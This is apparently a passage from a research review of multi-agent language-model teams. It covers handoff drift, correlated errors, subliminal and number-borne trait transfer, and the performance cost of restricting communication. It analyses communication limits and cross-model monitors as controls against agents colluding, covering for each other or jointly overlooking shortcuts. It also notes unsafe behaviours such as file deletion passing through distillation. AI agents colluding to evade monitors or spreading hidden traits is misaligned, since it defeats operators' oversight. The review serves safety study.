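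Before acting, each agent sends a single non-binding word, which game theorists call cheap talk. In an earlier experiment, adding this word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. El Mir and colleagues built on that experiment by limiting which agents could see whose words. The instructions told agents about the limits in only some trials. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted the stag, from 20 trials of five rounds per condition.

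| Whose words an agent sees | Agents told about the limits | Agents not told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Its two neighbours' in a ring | 5% | 100% |
| Only the hub's, unless it is the hub | 0% | 80% |

Missing words made little difference to agents that didn't know any were missing. El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because agents started to worry about players they couldn't see. That may be right, but the informed and uninformed versions also differed in other ways. The informed version asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, and the uninformed version left out the number of players. Even when every word was visible, cooperation was 30 points lower in the informed version, so the wording must have had some effect of its own.

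The results in the uninformed version are discouraging for limits on communication. The agents already leaned toward cooperating, and one word from part of the group was enough for them to act together. Removing links might do equally little to stop agents that lean toward covering for each other, although the agents in the game had no instructions against cooperating. Telling agents about the limits might do more to prevent collusion, but it could also damage the teamwork that the operator wants.

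### Why long chains drift

Agents in the naming game influence each other. In a transmission chain, influence runs only one way, but chains with many different starting points can still end with the same content.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed iterated learning, originally to explain why human languages have features in common. The first learner sees some examples of a language, forms a hypothesis about its rules, and uses the hypothesis to produce new examples. The next learner sees only those new examples, forms its own hypothesis, and so on. Each learner combines the examples it sees with a prior, meaning the probabilities it assigned to the possible languages before seeing any examples.

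If each learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability given the examples, the chain converges to the prior. After many learners, the chance of finding a particular language is the probability that learners gave it before seeing any examples. Once hypotheses follow the prior, they keep following it, because averaging a learner's updated beliefs over all the examples it expects to see gives back its prior. Giving each learner more examples slows the convergence but doesn't change the result. If learners always pick the most probable hypothesis instead, the result also depends on how much information each passes on.

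A two-state example shows how this could affect a team. Suppose agents hand on a progress note that says a certain test is unreliable, with a caveat that it still catches one serious bug. Each time an agent rewrites the note, it drops the caveat with probability 0.2. If the caveat is missing, an agent works it out and puts it back with probability 0.05. In the long run the share of chains without the caveat is

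0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 80%

The result approaches 80% from any starting point, because each handoff multiplies its distance from 80% by 1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.75.

| Handoffs | Caveat missing, if the first note had it | Caveat missing, if the first note lacked it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 46% | 88% |
| 5 | 61% | 85% |
| 10 | 75% | 81% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% |

Individual chains keep losing and regaining the caveat, so the 80% is the share of chains without it at any late point. More careful handoffs may only delay the drift. If the probabilities of losing and regaining the caveat are both halved, the process takes about twice as long but still ends at 80%. To change that share, the operator has to change the ratio of the two probabilities, for example by having someone check notes for missing caveats.

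A cap on the number of handoffs helps because it stops the process early. Access to the original source should help too, because the result assumes that learners see only their predecessor's output. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes the prediction as drift toward what learners expect and away from the evidence. A drawback of compartmentalization is that agents allowed to read only the latest summary, and not the logs behind it, cannot correct what earlier agents left out.

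### Telephone games with language models

Language models aren't ideal statistical learners, so experiments are needed to find out whether their chains behave like this. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started with 20 texts written by people and passed each through chains of 50 steps. At every step, a fresh copy of the model received the previous text with one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new text, or continue it. They tested six models and ran five chains for each combination of text, instruction and model.

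They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at every step. To find attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value at the end of a chain from its value in the original text:

final value = *a* + *b* × initial value

If *b* is 1, differences between the original texts do not shrink, and if *b* is 0, all chains end at the same value on average. The strength of the attractor is 1 − *b*, and its position is *a*/(1 − *b*), the value at which the line predicts no further change. With *a* = 9 and *b* = 0.25 for reading difficulty, texts move toward a difficulty of 12, and initial differences shrink by three quarters in 50 steps.

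Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. Positivity changed little when agents only rephrased. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini made them longer. Across properties, attractors were strongest when agents continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. This suggests that handoffs should leave agents little freedom, for instance by asking them to copy a list of open problems instead of writing a new account.

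The text after one step was often a poor guide to the text after fifty. When the models took inspiration from texts, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. The method finds attractors rather easily, since it counts any *b* between −1 and 1 as one, and every combination of model, task and property met that criterion. The models are also old, and the strongest drift was toward harmless text. But a similar drift could remove a blunt warning from a progress note along with the rudeness.

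Later work has found convergence in other kinds of chain. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reviews studies of repeated translation, paraphrasing and code rewriting. It describes structured convergence when a model repeatedly refactors the same code, which is closer to what a coding team does. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) studied models retrained over ten generations. The difference between five separate runs fell by more than half, which the paper interprets as movement toward a shared prior. Filtering the text for quality slowed the convergence, so checks between steps may also slow drift inside a team.

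Few of these chains carried knowledge that an agent needed for a task. Copying text exactly would prevent drift, but it can preserve bad content, as it did with some of the self-spreading ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested.

### Two copies in conversation

Attractors can appear with only two connected agents. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described conversations between two copies of the model that had no assigned task. In 90–100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or near-silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and had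 not intentionally trained the model for it.

Giving the model a task reduced the effect but did not remove it. In automated tests that assigned the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. Those were long exchanges with an auditor, so they don't show how often this would happen between agents writing software.

The theme varies by model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of a third-party summary of a 2026 Anthropic system card, lists the most common main topic in 200 such conversations per model. The topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). The Opus 4 figure is lower than in the original card, probably because it covers only the main topic. *Section 7* of the same summary reports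 that the newer Claude Mythos Preview mainly discussed uncertainty, and that 55% of its conversations ended in coherent loops of discussion about themselves instead of bliss or emoji. The original theme therefore became less prominent in some later models, but their conversations still converged.

Other companies' models do this too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) traced dialogues message by message and found that each model's dialogues ended on similar content, with some overlap between models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all moved to spiritual or purely symbolic exchanges before the halfway point and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the dialogues, which may have affected the labels.

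Cutting a mesh down to a ring would do nothing about this, because every remaining link still joins two agents that can talk indefinitely. Limiting the length of exchanges is more promising. When Anthropic let the two copies of Opus 4 end their conversation, they ended it after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual phase. A cap on turns could have a similar effect in a working team, unless the agents save the conversation in their notes and resume it in the next session.

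## How alike do agents behave when they exchange nothing?

Copies of one model often make the same choice without exchanging anything, because similar contexts lead them to similar outputs. Models from different developers also make many of the same errors. Limits on messages and shared files don't remove this similarity, which means that many agents can fail in the same way even when they can't communicate.

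### Why copies choose alike

A model turns the text in its context into probabilities for what comes next, and the software picks at random according to them. Two copies with the same context have the same probabilities, so they differ only in the random picks. If one option is much more likely than the rest, most copies will choose it, even when there are many alternatives.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives several examples of agents behaving alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that gave no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but all do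 better if everyone cooperates, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered their total reward.

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma could communicate, so that result may partly reflect their messages. The branch names are better evidence that agents behave alike without influencing each other, since the agents had all just started. Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

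The danger depends on whether bad behaviour is concentrated in particular situations. Suppose a model takes a certain improper shortcut 5% of the time overall, and 16 isolated copies of it face the same situation.

| When the model cuts the corner | Correlation between two copies | Chance that at least 8 of 16 do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of the time in every situation | 0 | Almost zero |
| Half the time in one situation in ten | 0.47 | 6% |
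| Always in one situation in twenty | 1 | 5% |

The correlation here is the variance across situations in the model's chance of cutting the corner, divided by 0.05 × 0.95. A developer who runs one agent once in each situation will measure about 5% in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the developer has to run the same situation many times.

### The effective number of independent agents

Suppose *n* agents make errors with variance *v*, and the average correlation between two agents' errors is *r*. The variance of their average error is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, whereas for independent agents it would be *v*/*n*. The group therefore averages out errors only as well as this number of independent agents:

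effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 agents with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of agents is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation | 4 agents | 16 agents | 100 agents | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
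| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

This number describes averages, and *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that it doesn't by itself limit how much a majority vote can help. Suppose 100 agents are each right 65% of the time. On 30% of questions they all give the same answer, and on the rest they answer independently, so the correlation is 0.3. Their majority is right about 89% of the time, compared with 72% for three independent agents. But all 100 are wrong together on about one question in ten. If a single shared failure would be a disaster, that rate matters more than the majority's accuracy.

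### Models from different developers

An operator who mixes models to avoid shared errors may still get them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figure was 42%, against about 13% at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different developers. If this pattern continues, better models will share more of their remaining errors.

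*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula above to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for simulated independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

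People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" were defensible answers. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.7. Mixing developers also made little difference. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, and each of the three most similar pairs joined models from different developers.

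Forecasting errors look even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research. But the measure probably overstates how much bias the models share, because it subtracts the outcome from the forecast. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely errs in the same direction.

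The evidence on shared ideas is more contested. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers from 25 models to open-ended prompts and found that a set of the 50 most similar answers typically came from about eight models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the earlier paper's main measure of similarity used answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline, even though answers to the same prompt resemble each other when they express different ideas. The earlier paper also had no human baseline. Some convergence remained under their stricter comparison. When they asked 15 newer models from three developers for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river, though time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics.

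### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait by training on unrelated data from a similar model that has it, an effect Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 as subliminal learning. For example, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard outputs containing anything besides numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student isn't given the teacher's instructions, but becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

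The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A likely reason is that when the two start from nearly the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it toward the teacher's unrelated tendencies.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they trained a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the context. In one case, a student model named wolves 50% of the time when the test used the same standard instructions as the training, but only 13% of the time when the test left them out, compared with 9% before training.

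Subliminal learning matters here only if a developer trains a later model on a team's output. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reports that a student trained on records of a teacher agent's actions acquired the teacher's tendency to delete files. Filtering the training data by content is not a reliable defence, because the filter in the original subliminal learning experiment removed everything except numbers and the trait still passed to the student. Using a student with a different base model from the teacher's should be safer.

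Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied a related effect that needs no training, so it could occur between agents while they work. They first tried every three-digit number in the instructions of Qwen2.5-7B to find those that made the model favour a particular animal. For instance, telling it to love 613 made it more likely to name the lion. They then put six agents in a chain, with each writing a message to the next, and told the first to love such a number and spread that love. They dropped the few runs in which a message named the animal.

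Talking about any number could change how often agents name lions, so the fair comparison is with random numbers. The first agent named lions about 20 times as often with lion-linked numbers as with random ones, and the sixth agent about twice as often. At the sixth agent, the difference was still statistically significant for three of the ten animals. The effect on truthfulness, tested in a chain of three agents, was much smaller. Numbers chosen to make the model more or less truthful changed the first agent's accuracy by 1 percentage point on average and the third agent's by 0.4.

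A filter that looks for lions or harmful requests would find nothing in these messages. Rewording them wouldn't help if the number stayed, and the agents in the chain already used their own words. But the number appeared in the text, so a filter that removed anything irrelevant to the task might stop the spread, as might a message form with no room for arbitrary numbers. The link between number and animal also differs from model to model, so in a mixed team, an agent running on another model might pass on the enthusiasm for 613 without acquiring any interest in lions.

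### Separating shared models from shared messages

When connected copies of a model behave alike, an observer can't tell how much of the similarity comes from the model and how much from the messages. An experiment could separate the two by giving the same tasks to teams of copies and teams of different models, with some teams of each type connected and others isolated. The correlations below are invented to show how to read the result.

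| | Isolated | Connected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of one model | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Different models | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With these numbers, cutting every link between 16 copies would raise their effective number from 2.1 to 2.9. Replacing the copies with different models would raise it to 2.6 if the links stayed and to 4.9 if they were also cut. The experiment would also need to control for the extra text that connected agents get and their chance to reconsider.

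*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) comes closest to this design. Teams of up to 30 agents answered questions independently and then revised their answers over two rounds. Depending on the condition, agents saw each other's answers, only their own, or unrelated text of similar length. On hard multiple-choice questions, copies of Qwen2.5-7B were already almost unanimous before any exchange, with agreement of 0.97 on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), so cutting links could have achieved almost nothing. On arithmetic problems with free-form answers, agreement started at 0.51 and rose to 0.78 after debate. Thirty debating agents produced about as much variety as 1.8 independent ones, compared with about 6 when agents saw only their own answers.

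Mixing three model families in debating teams raised the ceiling on the effective number of independent agents from about 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the arithmetic, still far short of 30. The measure also counts agreement on correct answers, which there is no reason to prevent.

Results from connected teams doing more realistic work are less encouraging about mixing models. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), agents reviewed code, job applicants and scientific papers over several rounds. Neither mixing model families nor rerunning a team with different random picks brought a noticeable benefit. Mixing didn't help because the families often had the same blind spots. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), a connected team of two different models still amplified bias, more than one of the single-model teams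 and less than the other. None of these studies compares all four kinds of team on misconduct such as reward hacking, so it is unknown how much similarity in misconduct restrictions could remove.

### Similar behaviour and joint action

Agents can behave alike without acting together. In joint action, each agent does its part because it expects the others to do theirs. The 18 agents with the same branch name had no such reason. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a job queue behaved alike in a way that hurt all of them. They flooded the queue with 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

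One way to distinguish the two is to change only the reward for matching. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs that couldn't communicate to name something, such as a letter or a city. Some pairs were rewarded for giving the same answer, some for giving different answers, and some for any valid answer. The 16 models agreed more when matching was rewarded and less when differing was rewarded, so they were adjusting to what they expected the other to do. When matching was rewarded, copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

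Copies can therefore coordinate by predicting each other, but only if one option stands out and their contexts are similar enough that each agent's own inclination is good evidence of what the others will do. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that models from the same family matched each other's choices better, but more reasoning didn't help. Longer reasoning often ended in an arbitrary rule such as picking the first option on the list, which fails if agents see the options in different orders. An operator could make coordination harder by shuffling each agent's list and varying the instructions. Hiding that the other agents are copies would probably do less, since telling models so barely changed the results in Ballestero and colleagues' study.

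Coordination by prediction also gets harder as more agents have to take part. If each copy picks the obvious option 90% of the time, two copies both pick it 81% of the time, but 16 all do so only 19% of the time. A plan that needs every agent is therefore unreliable when agents can't exchange messages. A writer and a reviewer who tacitly overlook each other's shortcuts each need to predict only one other agent, but because their jobs differ, each must predict what a copy would do in the other's position.

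Anderson recommends that monitors run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families. This should make it harder for a monitor and an agent to coordinate by predicting each other. It will help less with unintentional mistakes, because Kohli's results suggest that a monitor from another developer would still miss many of the same errors.

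## How much performance is lost when agents communicate less?

A safety measure's capability tax is the performance lost by using it. For limits on communication, this loss depends mostly on the task. Teams whose members hold different facts can lose most of their ability to find the right answer, while some other teams do better with fewer messages.

### What messages are worth

To measure the performance loss from a communication limit, a researcher would run the same team with and without the limit, using the same tools and total computing budget. The loss is the score without the limit minus the score with it, so a negative loss means the limit helped. Few experiments do exactly this. Most compare teams with single agents, which helps an operator decide whether to use a team but doesn't measure the effect of limiting its communication.

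Communication helps agents avoid duplicate work. Suppose 16 agents each pick one of 16 jobs at random without telling each other. On average they start only about 10 different jobs, and copies of one model may cover fewer because they tend to make the same choices. A shared list of claimed jobs prevents this duplication and takes only a few characters per agent.

Agents need to communicate more when they have to pool facts. Suppose four agents are choosing between suppliers A and B. All four know the same three points in favour of A, and each also knows one point in favour of B that the others don't. If all points count equally, B is the better choice by four points to three. But each agent knows only one of the points for B, so without discussion all four vote for A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

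Agents can also catch each other's mistakes, as long as they don't have the same blind spots.

However, agents use computing power to write and read messages. If each of 16 agents sends a 200-word update to everyone it is linked to, each agent reads 3,000 words per round in a mesh and 400 in a ring. The extra text can distract agents from their own work. Agents that would have found the right answer can also adopt a wrong one that they receive early.

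### A limit on what delegation can achieve

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove that a network of agents can't decide better on average than one ideal decision maker with the same information. Let *E* be everything the agents learn from outside, such as the request, documents and tool results. Let *Y* be the right answer and *A* the network's final choice. Then

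expected loss(*A*, *Y*) ≥ *V*(*E*)

where *V*(*E*) is the lowest expected loss that anyone who knows *E* could achieve. The proof relies on the fact that the agents' messages depend on the right answer only through *E*. The ideal decision maker could therefore imitate the whole network, including its random choices, and so can always do at least as well.

They also calculate how much accuracy is lost when a message is imprecise. Suppose an agent's evidence makes a claim 90% likely half the time and 50% likely the other half, but the agent reports "probably true" in both cases. The receiver's best estimate is then 70%. Under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the stated probabilities, the expected loss rises from 0.34 to 0.42. Under logarithmic loss, another standard measure, the total loss from successive handoffs is the sum of the losses at each one.

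The experiments used 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 mini answered 91% correctly alone, 41% in a relay of two agents and 23% in a relay of five, which is no better than guessing. A relay of three scored 44%, or 75% when the agents passed on probabilities. The way the relays were set up probably explains much of the drop, but the results show that the content of a message can matter more than the number of handoffs.

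The theorem doesn't account for several advantages of teams. A real model has a limited context and makes mistakes, so several agents that each read a manageable part of the evidence may do better than one that has to read all of it. The theorem also doesn't account for time, and 16 agents can finish sooner than one. Agents can also gather new evidence by running a test or searching a database. Ao and colleagues show that such evidence can allow a better decision than the best one possible without it, whereas a reviewer that only rereads the same text cannot. If agents start with different private facts, the limit still holds, but it doesn't determine which agents should share their facts with which others.

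An extra message could never harm an ideal agent, because the agent could ignore it. So when a team does better with fewer communication links, either the agents handled some messages badly or reading them used up the budget.

### The scaling study

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of team structures. The researchers, at Google and MIT, have since extended it to 260 combinations of task, model and structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, three agents worked in isolation and the software joined their answers without comparing them. The second was a star, with an orchestrator and three workers. The third was a mesh of three agents that debated for three rounds. The fourth was a hybrid, a star whose workers could also message each other.

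The nine models were three versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. All date from 2025 or earlier. The table gives average success rates on five of the six benchmarks. Some of these rates were calculated from the reported percentage changes.

| Task | One agent | Three isolated agents | Star | Mesh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
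| Office tasks with many tools (Workbench) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Planning in a game (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Average of these five | 48% | 39% | 47% | 49% |

On the sixth benchmark, the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, a single agent solved 34%, isolated agents 35% and the star 28%. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there mean little.

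Agents connected in a mesh performed 5 to 16 percentage points worse when they were isolated, about 10 on average. Replacing the mesh with a star lowered performance by about 2 points, though the star did slightly better on financial analysis. The loss from full isolation is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because nothing compared the isolated agents' answers or put them to a vote. An operator could keep agents apart and still have someone check their work.

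Financial analysis suited teams because agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. Even there, teams whose agents exchanged no messages achieved most of the gain over a single agent. In the planning game, agents had to craft items in a fixed order. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three steps. Teams invented separate jobs for researching the recipe and checking the inventory, then used their budget to discuss them. Every kind of team did much worse than a single agent, so a single agent is the better choice for such tasks.

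Kim, Gu and colleagues report that isolated agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for the mesh, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the star. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers, and are based on the text the agents produced while working. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict performance.

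They also report that performance levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. If this held generally, capping messages at that level would barely reduce performance. But the fitted curve is logarithmic, so it never stops rising, and the communicating teams had only three message rates (0.24, 0.39 and 0.41). Multiplying these by the average number of turns gives about 11 messages per task for all three kinds of team. We therefore can't infer much from the data about how well a team would perform if it sent half or twice as many messages.

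Coordination overhead grows quickly with team size. The study's formula predicts 69 turns for a team of 6 and 157 for a team of 10, compared with about 7 for one agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents developing web applications, notes that earlier research mostly examined communication and team size separately. Overhead measured with three agents may therefore not apply to teams of 16.

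### Newer models and a failed prediction

Kim, Gu and colleagues repeated the web research test with three newer models and found that communication still helped, but less consistently. Meshes again beat isolated teams, by 13 points with GPT-5.2, 10 with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 4 with Gemini 3.0 Flash. But isolated teams of Gemini agents did slightly better than a single agent, which was not true of the older models on average.

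The study also gives a rule of thumb that teams stop outperforming a single agent once that agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 further cases. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The team had a star structure, in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor answered questions about company policy.

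The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed technical checks, and tied in the other. On average, it trailed by 28 points. In the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45% and the rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Conversations in which the team ran out of budget accounted for about three quarters of the loss. Without the budget cap, in two low-scoring combinations from the telecoms domain, the team matched the single agent in one, using 5.5 times as much text, and trailed by 10 points in the other.

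In this team, only the database agent could see the descriptions of the database tools, so the orchestrator gave orders without knowing the tools' names or what details they needed. Only a quarter of its orders to change data went through exactly as written. Showing it the descriptions raised this to 13 of 18 in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the full experiment with this fix. Compartmentalization can cause the same problem, because the agent that plans the work often needs to know what the others can do.

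### Moderately sparse networks

Researchers first became interested in sparse networks because they were cheaper to run. In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024), Li, Du and colleagues reported that agents shown only some of the others' answers did about as well as agents shown all of them, or better, while reading much less text. They used GPT and Mistral models that are now old.

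Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for the reason. They had six GPT-3.5 agents answer general knowledge questions. They started with every possible link between the agents and removed links at random until only a chain remained. They then made one agent give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the team normally got right, and gave one agent the right answer on 500 questions that the team normally got wrong.

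With fewer links between agents, a planted error was less likely to spoil the final answer. Its measured influence was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the full network. But a planted correct answer was also less likely to get through, and its influence was 10.5% higher in the full network than in the chain. Accuracy was highest in networks with an intermediate number of links, which still passed on correct answers but spread fewer errors.

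They also compared fixed layouts using teams of four to six GPT-4o agents. Averaged over six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, accuracy was 82.2% when every agent was linked to every other, 84.5% in a chain and 85.3% in a random network. Removing links therefore raised accuracy by about 2 to 3 points. However, a debate, in which agents also read each other's answers, reached 87.5%, so how agents used the answers mattered at least as much as how many links they had. When one agent was given a malicious instruction, the performance of simple layouts with few links, such as chains and trees, fell by up to 11.8%, perhaps because messages couldn't be routed around that agent.

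All the agents in these tests saw the full question, and none held a fact that the others needed. Removing links should do the least harm in this situation, so the results are a poor guide to teams whose members read different documents or work on different parts of a program.

### When the decisive facts are scattered

Anthropic tested hidden profiles in August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the worse option, while the facts that favoured the better one were scattered among them. Each model went through 400 such decisions.

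Single agents that had all the facts picked the better option nearly every time. When the facts were split among agents that could talk freely, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents picked it about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17–36% of the time. Splitting the facts therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points for the best model and more than 60 for the others. Agents either didn't mention what only they knew or didn't press the point once the group seemed to agree.

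Anthropic did not test groups that couldn't talk. In a task built this way, however, agents that can't talk have little reason to choose the better option, so the performance loss from isolating Mythos 5 agents could approach 85 points. The loss for the weaker models can't exceed about 17–36 points, because they gained so little from discussion. Limits on communication may therefore reduce performance more for better models on this kind of task. Giving one agent all the facts would be a simpler remedy than adding communication links, but it would give up the secrecy that compartmentalization is meant to provide.

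### Swarms that search and swarms that build

Anthropic also compared how teams of agents and independent agents find security flaws in software. In the team version, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and submitted them to a separate agent that decided whether each flaw was real and new. The independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

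With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token. But about half of its findings were outside the core directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods found flaws at comparable rates. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from the freedom to choose where to search, which an operator could also give to isolated agents.

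The two approaches had only 12 findings in common, so each found flaws that the other missed. The agents in the team built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this sort of coordination to be the better approach in future. In these results, though, isolating agents that search separate code caused almost no loss of performance per unit of computing.

Agents that build something together depend on each other much more. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game, again with a forum and a shared code repository. The games were bad whether the agents organized themselves, had assigned roles or worked under a designated chief executive. Teams of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Teams running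 on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because the agents kept to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files heavily and merged most of their changes.

Teams whose agents already avoid each other's files might lose little performance if an operator formally separated the agents. Sonnet 5 teams would probably lose more. Every team's game was bad, so the experiment can't show how much separation would hurt the final product.

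Agents that can communicate don't always use that ability to divide the work. Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together while each created something impressive. Over half of the agents chose to build either ray tracers, which render images by simulating light, or compilers that can compile themselves. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

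*WybeCoder* (2026) gives a more favourable result for sharing. Its GPT-5 agents split a programming problem into subgoals and build on each other's results to produce code with a proof that it works. Giving all the model calls to one team worked better than dividing them between two separate teams, up to a total of about 1,200 calls. For agents working in sequence, this advantage ended at about 22 calls. Splitting a team that shares partial results could therefore reduce performance even when hundreds of calls are available, although two separate attempts eventually do better than one larger one.

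### Do sparse networks solve hard problems better?

Studies of people have produced conflicting results. In 1951, the psychologist Harold Leavitt gave each member of a five-person group a card with five symbols and asked the group to find the one symbol they all had. Members could pass notes only along permitted links. On their fastest trials, groups arranged in a star finished sooner than groups in a ring. Ring groups sent more messages and made more errors, but their members enjoyed the work more. The star suited this task, which only required collecting facts in one place. Marvin Shaw's 1964 review of such experiments found that less centralized networks usually did better on harder problems.

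In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated agents working on problems with many good but imperfect solutions. Each agent copied its best-performing neighbour's solution if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. Densely connected networks improved faster at first, but soon every agent had the same mediocre solution and the search stalled. Sparse networks kept a wider variety of solutions and found better ones in the end.

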